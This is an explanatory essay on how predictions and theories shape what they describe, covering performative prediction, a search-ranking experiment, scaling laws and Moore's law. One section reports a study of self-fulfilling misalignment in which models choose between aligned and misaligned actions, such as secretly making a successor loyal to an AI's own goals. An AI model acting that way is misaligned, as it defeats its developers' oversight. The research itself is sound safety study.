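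If any part of the condition fails, there are cases in which retraining never settles. In one of the paper's examples, which has the same sudden jump as the election, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

The theorem doesn't cover modern neural networks, whose losses are generally not convex, and it doesn't give the size of ε in a real market or bank. Perdomo and colleagues ran simulations with real credit data, but they assumed a formula for how applicants would change their details in response to the model, so the simulations don't measure how strongly actual applicants respond.

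### Exaggeration can reduce error

A stable forecast isn't always the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues show this with biased coins whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point above that in the forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance of heads. The error in the last column is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

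| Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The stable forecast is 63.3%, which is exactly right. A forecast of 70% is 5 points too high, but it has a lower error because it makes the coin land heads 65% of the time, and such a coin is easier to predict than one that lands heads 63.3% of the time. In the paper's notation, where μ is the coin's original bias and ε is the strength of the feedback, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The two are equal only when ε is zero.

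Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters do best by stating what they believe, provided the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, is about AI forecasters whose predictions do affect the outcome. One commenter there explains that, as in the coin example, a forecaster can score better either by being more accurate or by making the outcome more predictable. The commenter suggests that this might explain human overconfidence, because people who are sure of success may be more likely to succeed.

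Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are close when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is strongly convex. Without conditions like these, the difference can be large. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) developed methods for minimising the performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model is stable.

Perdomo took up the 1954 question again and showed that a forecaster can find valid forecasts efficiently, even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump. The forecaster does not need to know how people react. In each round, the forecaster announces a forecast, observes the outcome, and chooses the next forecast to offset past errors in similar cases. After many rounds, each new forecast is made with a rule picked at random from the earlier rounds. The error shrinks with the square root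 of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. The result requires that outcomes be bounded and that forecasts change only the outcomes, not the facts the forecasts are based on. A bank's forecasts would fail the second requirement if applicants closed credit cards to look safer.

The forecasts match outcomes on average, both overall and within every group on a list chosen beforehand. Perdomo notes that someone looking at the resulting data might think the forecaster was "just a great predictor" and had no effect on the outcomes.

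He also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Suppose an event is 1 percentage point more likely than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and 1 point less likely if it is higher. No single forecast is right. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but the event then happens about half the time and the forecasts don't help predict when. The average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as it can be in this example. If the forecaster always said 0%, the event would happen 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01.

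Accuracy may not be the right goal. The bank could make its forecasts more accurate by pushing default rates towards 100%, which would be terrible for its borrowers. When using a model changes the outcome, people choosing between models have to decide which outcomes are better, and they can't do that from stability and low error alone.

### Measuring the effect of search rankings

*Performative Power* (Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of how much a digital platform can steer its users. An investigator chooses an outcome, such as whether a user clicks on a certain link, and a set of changes the platform could make. For each change, the investigator works out how much the outcome would differ for each user and averages these differences over all users. The platform's performative power is the largest of these averages.

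This measure appeals to competition regulators because it doesn't require them to define a market or model how consumers think, both of which are hard for a free search engine. The number still depends heavily on regulators' choices, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, acknowledge that its legal relevance also depends on those choices.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), which borrows MacKenzie's title, measured performative power in online search, meaning how much a search engine can change what people click by rearranging its results. The paper examines a 2017 case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion. The Commission found that Google had moved rival price-comparison services down its search results while showing its own in prominent boxes. How much this mattered depends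 on whether people click on a link because it is the best one or because it is at the top.

To find out, they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. This took around 40 milliseconds, too short for users to notice. Someone who repeated a search got the same arrangement. The researchers ignored the first four days of each participant's clicks in case people behaved differently while the study was fresh in their minds. Over five months, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 were usable.

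People clicked on Google's first result 43% of the time when it was in its usual place and 24% of the time when it was moved to second, a fall of about 44%. Moving it to third reduced its clicks by more than half. In the 3.2% of cases where Google would have shown a shopping box, the result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and shown below advertisements and boxes than when it was first on a page without them.

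These figures probably underestimate performative power, because its definition counts changes in either direction. If a swap makes some users more likely to click a link and others less likely, the two effects partly cancel in the average click rate.

In every arrangement Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested, the first result got the most clicks. An engine that reordered results by total clicks would therefore tend to keep its starting order, even if that order was wrong, which is why they describe all these rankings as close to performatively stable. Yet Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there. So the ranking partly influenced what people clicked on and partly reflected what they wanted, and the researchers could separate the two effects only by randomly swapping results.

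The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, and only 1.1% of the clicks were on Bing, the other search engine in the study. But the Commission's figures for a two-place drop in Britain were similar, which makes it less likely that this group was unusual. A bigger uncertainty is what would happen if a search engine always ranked results badly. An earlier experiment on Bing, which came up in the Google case, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. People might learn to look further down the page or switch to a competitor, so a permanent change could have a smaller effect than an occasional swap.

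### Network theory built into software

A platform can also build a social theory into its software. Healy (2015), in *The Performativity of Networks*, argues that social network analysis, the study of who is connected to whom, is performative in the same sense as finance theory. The two fields developed in similar ways, and both gave people practical tools and algorithms that brought the world closer to the theory. Grabher and König, in *Performing network theory*, find that sites such as LinkedIn and Twitter increasingly draw on models from network research in their algorithms. Shalizi (2011), in *The Engineers of Human Sociality*, credits Healy with the idea that these companies engage in "centrally planned social engineering" inspired by sociology.

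Sociologists have long known that two people are more likely to become friends if they have a friend in common. Suppose this happens to 10 out of 100 such pairs on a social network in a year. An engineer who knows the theory adds a feature that suggests friends of friends, and the number rises to 25. The users don't need to know or believe the theory for this to happen. A researcher who studies the site's records will find strong support for the theory, but may not learn how people make friends without software prompting them.

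This makes Barnesian performativity quite plausible for network theory, though a link on a website is not the same as a friendship. Some suggested pairs would have connected anyway, and others may never speak to each other. The company could find out how many would have connected anyway by withholding suggestions from randomly chosen circles of friends. If it withheld them from individual users instead, those users would still receive requests from people who had seen suggestions.

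### Text about AI and the behaviour of AI

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind modern chatbots, learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. That text includes novels about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on it will learn that AIs behave this way, and will do the same when told that it is an AI. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against the developers' intentions.

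Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models from scratch. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) each. They were trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality material. One model got the ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and plot summaries, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

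They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a short scenario with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the 2,671 questions based on articles, with thousands of documents per question. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

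| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The evidence for the negative prophecy is much weaker. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the score by only 6 points on the article questions, from 45% to 51%, and made no difference on the others. Random answering would score 50%, so the rise could mean that the model preferred the aligned answer less strongly, rather than that it was inclined to misbehave.

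The filtered model made misaligned choices 14 to 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, which is better evidence that existing discussion of AI does some harm. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the comparison can't show which kind was responsible.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same kind of additional training that companies use before release to make a model helpful and discourage harmful answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model then chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on positive documents did so 9% of the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make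 it easier for later training to target. They did find lasting increases in misalignment when they added the negative documents only near the end of the original training.

Timing also mattered for the positive documents. Adding them only in the last 1% of that training gave a rate of 15.2% after the additional training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. All the versions with positive documents scored lower on seven tests of general ability, by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

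These results call for caution for several reasons. Training each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the researchers trained each version only once and can't say how much the results would vary by chance. The models chose between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a task over hours with access to real tools. The additional training left out reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which is common at leading AI companies and might remove the effect. The positive documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to misbehave much more broadly.

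The experiment still shows what would have happened without the descriptions, which MacKenzie could not establish for options. But it covers only half of the loop, from text to behaviour. In the bank's case, the forecasts changed the defaults, which then changed the forecasts. To test the full loop here, people would write about how the trained models behaved, researchers would train new models on that writing, and the cycle would repeat. A few rounds would show whether the effect fades, settles or grows.

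## How scaling laws decide which AI models are built

Training a large language model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once at full size. The developer therefore has to choose in advance how big the model will be and how much text to train it on. Scaling laws are formulas that help with this choice by relating a model's loss, or prediction error, to its size, the amount of training data and the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training).

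*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a scaling law to recommend very large models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used a different one to recommend smaller models trained on much more text. Because the advice changed, we can ask whether developers followed it and whether doing so made the advice more accurate.

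### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L: the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next
- N: the number of parameters in the model
- D: the number of tokens of training text
- E: the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly
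- A and a: constants that set how much a limited model size adds to the loss, and how quickly this shrinks as N grows
- B and b: the same for a limited amount of data

They fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Doubling the number of parameters therefore cuts the size term by about 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by about 18%.

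Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more operations per parameter to adjust the parameters afterwards.

With a fixed budget, a bigger model means less text. The best split is the one where 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data, which happens when

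aA/N^a = bB/D^b

The best N therefore grows in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)), where C is the compute. With the constants above, the exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried two other methods, which gave almost exactly 0.5 for each exponent, so they recommended increasing model size and data at the same rate.

### From small runs to a large one

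One of these methods shows quite clearly how cheap experiments become an instruction for an expensive one:

1. Choose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. For each budget, train models of several sizes, giving each model as many tokens as the budget allows.
2. Plot the final loss against model size for each budget. The points form a valley, because small models can't learn enough from the text and large ones don't see enough of it. Fit a curve to find the bottom.
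3. Plot the best sizes against the budgets on logarithmic scales, draw a straight line through them, and extend it to the budget of the planned model.

DeepMind had recently used about 5.76 × 10²³ operations to train a model called Gopher. That was almost 200 times the largest compute budget in those experiments, so applying the line to Gopher required a big extrapolation. All three methods put the best size for Gopher's budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters, but Gopher had 280 billion.

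The table shows the valley that the fitted formula predicts for a budget of 5.88 × 10²³ operations.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 billion | 4.9 trillion | 1.933 |
| 40 billion | 2.45 trillion | 1.930 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 140 billion | 0.7 trillion | 1.954 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 1.983 |

For a fixed compute budget, loss changes little near the ideal model size, so a developer can train a model half or twice that size with only slightly higher loss. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 70 billion parameters for their model, Chinchilla, partly because a larger model would have been less efficient to run and a smaller one would have needed even more training text.

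### What developers built

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of data to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following them would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, while a developer following Hoffmann and colleagues would use about 3.2 times as many of each. The gap widens as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the first developer would use 155 times the parameters and the second 32 times.

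The model sizes and token counts in the next table come from Hoffmann and colleagues. The last two columns show the number of parameters each rule gives for the compute the developer used. For Hoffmann's rule, the calculation uses about 20 tokens per parameter, the rule of thumb given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Kaplan's rule (billions) | Hoffmann's rule (billions) |
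|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 520 | 51 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 | 300 | 1.7 | 520 | 52 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 730 | 65 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 168 | 1.2 | 280 | 34 |
| MT-NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 1,080 | 85 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 820 | 70 |

Before Chinchilla, developers used their compute to train larger models, as Kaplan's rule recommended. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But none of the developers followed it exactly. Their models were a third to a half the size it recommended, though this comparison is rough because the rule assumes training in small batches, and larger batches use more compute. Kaplan and colleagues had noted that researchers usually train smaller models for longer than is ideal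 because of hardware constraints.

Kaplan's rule doesn't explain why developers kept using about 300 billion tokens. From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, compute rose by a factor of about 2.7. For that increase, the rule called for twice the parameters and 30% more text, but MT-NLG had three times the parameters and was trained on 10% less text. Its developers may have been copying GPT-3's setup, or they may have wanted the publicity of a record parameter count. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the 300 billion tokens both to Kaplan's rule and to GPT-3's example.

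Developers' response to the changed advice is better evidence. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024), Hoffmann's paper started a trend towards smaller models trained on more data. If developers had favoured huge models only for publicity, a paper about training efficiency shouldn't have changed their minds. Effective performativity therefore seems well supported here. It is harder to say how much the scaling laws influenced any one decision, especially because OpenAI stopped publishing the size and training compute of its main models with GPT-4. Internal planning documents from 2020 to 2023 would help a lot.

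### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same compute. The fitted formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, equivalent to giving the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 13.6% and 14.4%, respectively.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lowest possible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Added by limited size, A/N^a | 0.05 | 0.08 |
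| Added by limited data, B/D^b | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a lack of data. An extra 1% of text would have reduced its loss about four times as much as an extra 1% of parameters. By the same formula, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens could have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of the compute.

Chinchilla did perform better than Gopher. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher answered 60%. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher scored 54.4%.

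This didn't test the rule alone, because DeepMind had also changed the algorithm that adjusts the parameters and stored them more precisely during training, and both changes seem to have helped. Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which was more likely to include some of the test material. A smaller comparison avoids most of these problems. Hoffmann and colleagues used 10²¹ operations each to train a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to their own recommendation, and one of 4.74 billion, close to Kaplan's. They kept the other settings as similar as they could, and the smaller model had the lower loss.

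### Why the two fits disagreed

Pearce and Song trace much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's count left out the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary, because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws". Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters, but in a model with 10 million other parameters they can double the total. Excluding them makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does, and most of Kaplan's models were small enough for this to affect the results.

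To check, Pearce and Song assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct and calculated what a researcher would have found using only models of Kaplan's sizes and leaving out the embeddings. They got an exponent for size of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter, but 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian and colleagues instead reproduced Kaplan's experiment and corrected one thing at a time, in over 900 training runs on two web text datasets. They started from Kaplan's raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 to allow for their batch size.

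| Setup, with each correction added in turn | Exponent for size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for size, RefinedWeb |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually raise it gradually at the start of training (warmup) and lower it later (decay). Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size. For small models, the best point to stop training was often before the warmup ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. This made the best amount of data seem to barely grow with compute.

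Hoffmann and colleagues' rule was better than the old one, but their explanation of why the old one had failed was mostly wrong. They blamed the disagreement between the two rules on learning-rate decay, and correcting this made little difference.

Hoffmann's numbers also needed revision. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the formula from partly reconstructed data, disputed the fit's confidence intervals. Pearce and Song list the replication's revised constants, which give predicted losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's predicted advantage is only about half as large as under Hoffmann's constants, but the exponent for model size rises to 0.51, even closer to equal growth in model size and training data.

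### The first rule did not make itself true

MacKenzie argued that a badly wrong option formula would not have lasted, because its users would have lost money. We can check a similar prediction with Kaplan's rule for AI models. For about two years, developers who followed the rule built models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on, and widespread use of the rule did not make such models any better. When a smaller model trained on more data outperformed a larger one that used the same compute, developers changed course.

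Option traders can move a price towards a formula's value by trading, but a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens reaches the same loss however many engineers believe that's enough data.

The error lasted for two years despite the huge sums at stake, I think mainly because developers rarely trained two large models with the same budget. Each new model was better than the last because it used more compute, so the rule appeared to be working. Someone who sells options too cheaply eventually sees a loss on their books, but developers who use an inefficient rule only miss out on a better model that nobody has built.

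Using a scaling rule could make it somewhat more accurate. If everyone trains with 20 tokens per parameter, engineers will find the settings that work best at that ratio, and those settings may put other ratios at a disadvantage. Porian and colleagues raised this concern about their own work, because they had tuned their settings only on runs at that ratio, but they estimated that the effect on their conclusions was probably small. A proper test would require tuning the settings separately at every ratio and checking whether the best ratio changes.

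### Keeping models on the curve

Developers also use a simpler kind of scaling law that predicts a large model's loss from its compute. Barnesian performativity is more plausible here, because engineers who want to plan with the predicted curve have a reason to choose methods whose results stay on it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that a large focus of the project was building software and training methods that "scale predictably", because adjusting the settings extensively on a run as large as GPT-4's was not feasible. OpenAI trained small models with the same methods, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve in which loss falls towards a minimum as compute rises. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.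 The company says the prediction was highly accurate.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the group it plotted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

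Such accuracy could come from a natural regularity in training or from the engineers' own corrections. Suppose a developer's curve predicts a loss of 1.90, but partway through training the model seems to be heading for 1.95. The engineers look for a fault, find and fix some corrupted data, and the model finishes at 1.90. It lies on the curve because they used the curve to detect the problem. They would have had much less reason to look for a fault if the model had been heading for 1.85, so this kind of correction improves runs that do worse than predicted but leaves unexpectedly good ones alone.

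The GPT-4 report supports part of this story. OpenAI selected its methods for predictability, and the report says that testing predictions against the final run served "to increase confidence in our training". But it gives no example of a run that departed from the predicted curve and had to be repaired. It also says that power laws describe the loss of "properly-trained" models, so a run that misses the curve can count as badly trained instead of as evidence against the law. That is reasonable if the engineers can find the fault by other means, but if missing the curve is the only sign of a fault, no run can count against the law.

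OpenAI still described its models in terms of scaling in 2025. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that GPT-4.5 was proof that scaling could continue and was "the point that lies at that next order of magnitude". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) likewise called the model a step forward in scaling up. Chen was promoting a product and gave no measurements, so his remark is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 was on the scaling curve, but it does suggest that OpenAI judged its models by that curve. Users cared about other things. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the commentator tmychow recalls that the launch highlighted small improvements over an older model, and that OpenAI announced GPT-4.5's retirement about six weeks later.

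Porian and colleagues provide experimental evidence that tuning produces regular curves. A simple curve fitted to runs that used little compute predicted the results of runs that used more, and it did so well when they had tuned the settings for each model size but poorly when they had not. They concluded that a predictable trend is a sign of good settings. Engineers who agree will naturally treat an irregular trend as a fault.

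But the tuning mostly changed the small models. Shortening the warmup and adjusting the other settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in the runs that used the least compute, and by very little in those that used the most. So the corrections may have mainly made small runs better for predicting large ones, which is a weaker effect than changing how the large models turn out. The experiments used at most about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, around 4,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and the results could be different at GPT-3's scale.

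### Would the curve exist anyway?

There is a good case for the alternative view that the scaling curves come from the data and the mathematics of learning, and that engineers only discovered them.

Researchers observed power laws before developers used them to plan very large language models. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, point to a 2017 study that found such laws in image, language and audio tasks. They also note that the law could fail if loss stopped falling as compute grew, regardless of what engineers expected.

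Theory also gives reasons to expect a curve of roughly this shape. Kasy (2026) explains in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* that a model with too little data mistakes random patterns for real ones, while a model that is too simple misses real patterns. More data helps with the first problem and more parameters with the second, but each addition helps less than the one before. Porian and colleagues cite two theoretical papers that derive the exponent of 0.5 for much simpler learning systems, without adjusting anything to match Chinchilla.

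Finally, engineers may not be able to change the scaling curve much. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and found only slight changes in loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. If such different designs reach nearly the same loss, choosing between them for their predictability can't change it much.

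These arguments make it very unlikely that scaling laws exist because people believe in them. Belief could still have a smaller effect, because the constants in the laws depend on the methods people use. For one simpler type of neural network, Porian and colleagues report an estimated exponent for size of 0.35 instead of 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods that make loss fall faster. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a co-author of Kaplan's paper, said in a podcast quoted by Willison (2024) that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but empirical regularities.

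Scaling laws can also influence which methods developers pursue. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain that engineers compare designs on small models because they expect the results to carry over to large ones. Suppose one design has a loss of 2.5 in a small test and improves by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in compute, while another starts at 2.6 and improves by 0.15. With 10,000 times the compute, the second design would have the lower loss, at 2.0 compared with 2.1. A developer who tests both only at the small scale would pick the first design, while one who fits a curve to several small runs of each can pick the second, provided the results are regular enough to fit. If the second design gives erratic results at small scales, it may never be trained at a large one, and the only large models will be those whose designs gave predictable results when small.

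Kasy argues that companies concluded from scaling laws that they could not win by clever design alone, which encouraged them to invest in compute and data. If fewer people then tried unusual designs at large scale, there were fewer chances to disprove the finding that design hardly matters. To measure this effect, researchers could pick designs at random, including some that did badly or erratically in small tests, and train them all at a moderately large scale. If most of them landed near the usual curve, the choice of which designs to scale up would have had little effect on the curve.

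### How practice has moved away from the rules

Hoffmann's rule minimises the loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run their models. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that many developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Porian and colleagues cite Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B as models trained beyond the compute-optimal point.

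Developers can break the 20-token rule while still relying on the formula behind it, and use that formula to estimate when a smaller model trained on more data would take less compute overall. Its constants imply that a model with 10 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after training on about 14.5 trillion tokens. That training would take about 47% more compute than Chinchilla's, but the model would then need only 20 billion operations to process each token, compared with Chinchilla's 140 billion. After processing about 2.3 trillion tokens for users, the smaller model would have used less compute in total.

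But that model would have about 1,450 tokens per parameter, and a formula fitted at one ratio can be badly wrong at another. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested this by fitting laws to runs at a single ratio and using them to predict runs at other ratios. Hoffmann's formula averaged an R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's averaged 0.50, where 1 is perfect accuracy.

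A developer who always follows the 20-token rule has a problem similar to that of the bank whose forecasts had become stable. The developer gets data only from models that follow the rule, and so can't learn how other proportions would have performed. Training small models for longer also tests the formula at proportions that no one following the rule would try.

Researchers are still revising the scaling formula. Hoffmann's version treats the effects of size and data on the loss as separate, while Kaplan's has them interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both. On one set of training runs, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of that of Hoffmann's formula, but the two were nearly equal for the most distant predictions. If developers had been making choices that strongly pushed their models to fit Hoffmann's formula, one might expect it to be harder to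 beat. However, these runs came from research experiments and may not resemble those of leading developers.

Following Hoffmann's rule may even undermine one of its assumptions. The runs behind it used mostly fresh text, but the rule requires data to grow in proportion to model size, and by its estimates a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens. Kasy thinks developers have already used most of the text they can get. If they start repeating text, and a repeated token improves a model less than a new one, the formula will predict losses that are too low. This would be counterperformativity, though developers who ignored the rule might eventually have run short of text too.

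The formula also covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now use a lot of compute for later stages, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and for letting models work longer before they answer. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, by the research group Epoch AI, attributes GPT-5's smaller training budget to OpenAI's decision to prioritize these later stages, where an extra dollar brought better returns. It adds that OpenAI couldn't yet scale them up to GPT-4.5's level of compute. If this outside estimate is right, OpenAI gave up a larger pre-training run when it found a better use for the money, even though it had just presented GPT-4.5 as proof that the curve still held.

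## Whether forecasts of AI growth bring that growth about

A scaling law predicts the loss a developer can expect from a given amount of compute, but not when developers will use that much. Forecasting how much AI will improve per year therefore also requires a guess about how quickly developers will increase their compute, which depends on what people decide to spend. Believing that AI will keep growing could well lead people to pay for that growth, whereas believing in Kaplan's scaling law didn't make it correct.

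Hoffmann's formula shows how much the spending matters. If developers split compute optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss (the part above E) is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b). With Hoffmann's constants, that exponent is about −0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes roughly 100 times as much compute.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Compute after three years | Fall in reducible loss after three years | Years to halve reducible loss |
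|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fivefold | 125 times | 52% | 2.9 |
| Threefold | 27 times | 39% | 4.2 |
| Twofold | 8 times | 27% | 6.7 |
| None | the same | 0% | never |

The same scaling law applies to every row. The top row is close to what happened for a long time, since Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had been growing four to five times a year. A researcher who plotted those models' losses against their release dates would see a smooth trend and might mistake it for a property of the technology. If companies then cut compute growth to twofold a year, the trend would bend sharply even though the scaling law still held.

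### Moore's law

The chip industry has had a forecast with dates in it for about sixty years. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, predicted how many components a chip would hold. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that Moore's argument was about cost. Processing a silicon wafer costs much the same however many components are on it, so putting more on each chip makes each component cheaper. But past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore used five data points spanning a few years to estimate the number of components per chip that made each one cheapest, and found that it was doubling every year. Ten more doublings would multiply it by about a thousand, to 65,000 components in 1975. The forecast was quite accurate.

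In 1975 Moore predicted that growth in the number of components per chip would slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Engineers had gained a lot by packing circuits more cleverly, and he expected a new kind of memory chip to use up most of the space that was left. Those chips failed because they were too sensitive to background radiation, so the slowdown came almost at once. He was right about the new rate, but chips held fewer components than he had predicted.

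Moore's forecast can't have started the growth in components per chip. According to the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, component counts had already doubled in each of the four years before his article. At most, the forecast kept the growth going or made it steadier.

MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), argued that trends in technology persist partly because technologists expect them to. His main example was the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed on how fast speeds would rise, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA 10 told MacKenzie that it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor, and adjusted the design to reach that speed. A microchip expert expected chips to become about four times as fast, so the designer got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. If the expert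 had expected chips to become five times as fast, the extra processors would have needed to add only a factor of two.

The forecast also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. Designers and their managers used the expected speed to judge how much ambition was realistic. So a forecast can make progress steadier without making it faster overall.

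### The roadmaps

Supercomputer designers could each follow the trend on their own, but chipmakers depended on other companies. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, by the historian Cyrus Mody, explains that making a chip takes many connected steps, and changing one usually requires changing others. Different firms supply the machines and materials, and they have to start work on them long before chipmakers need them.

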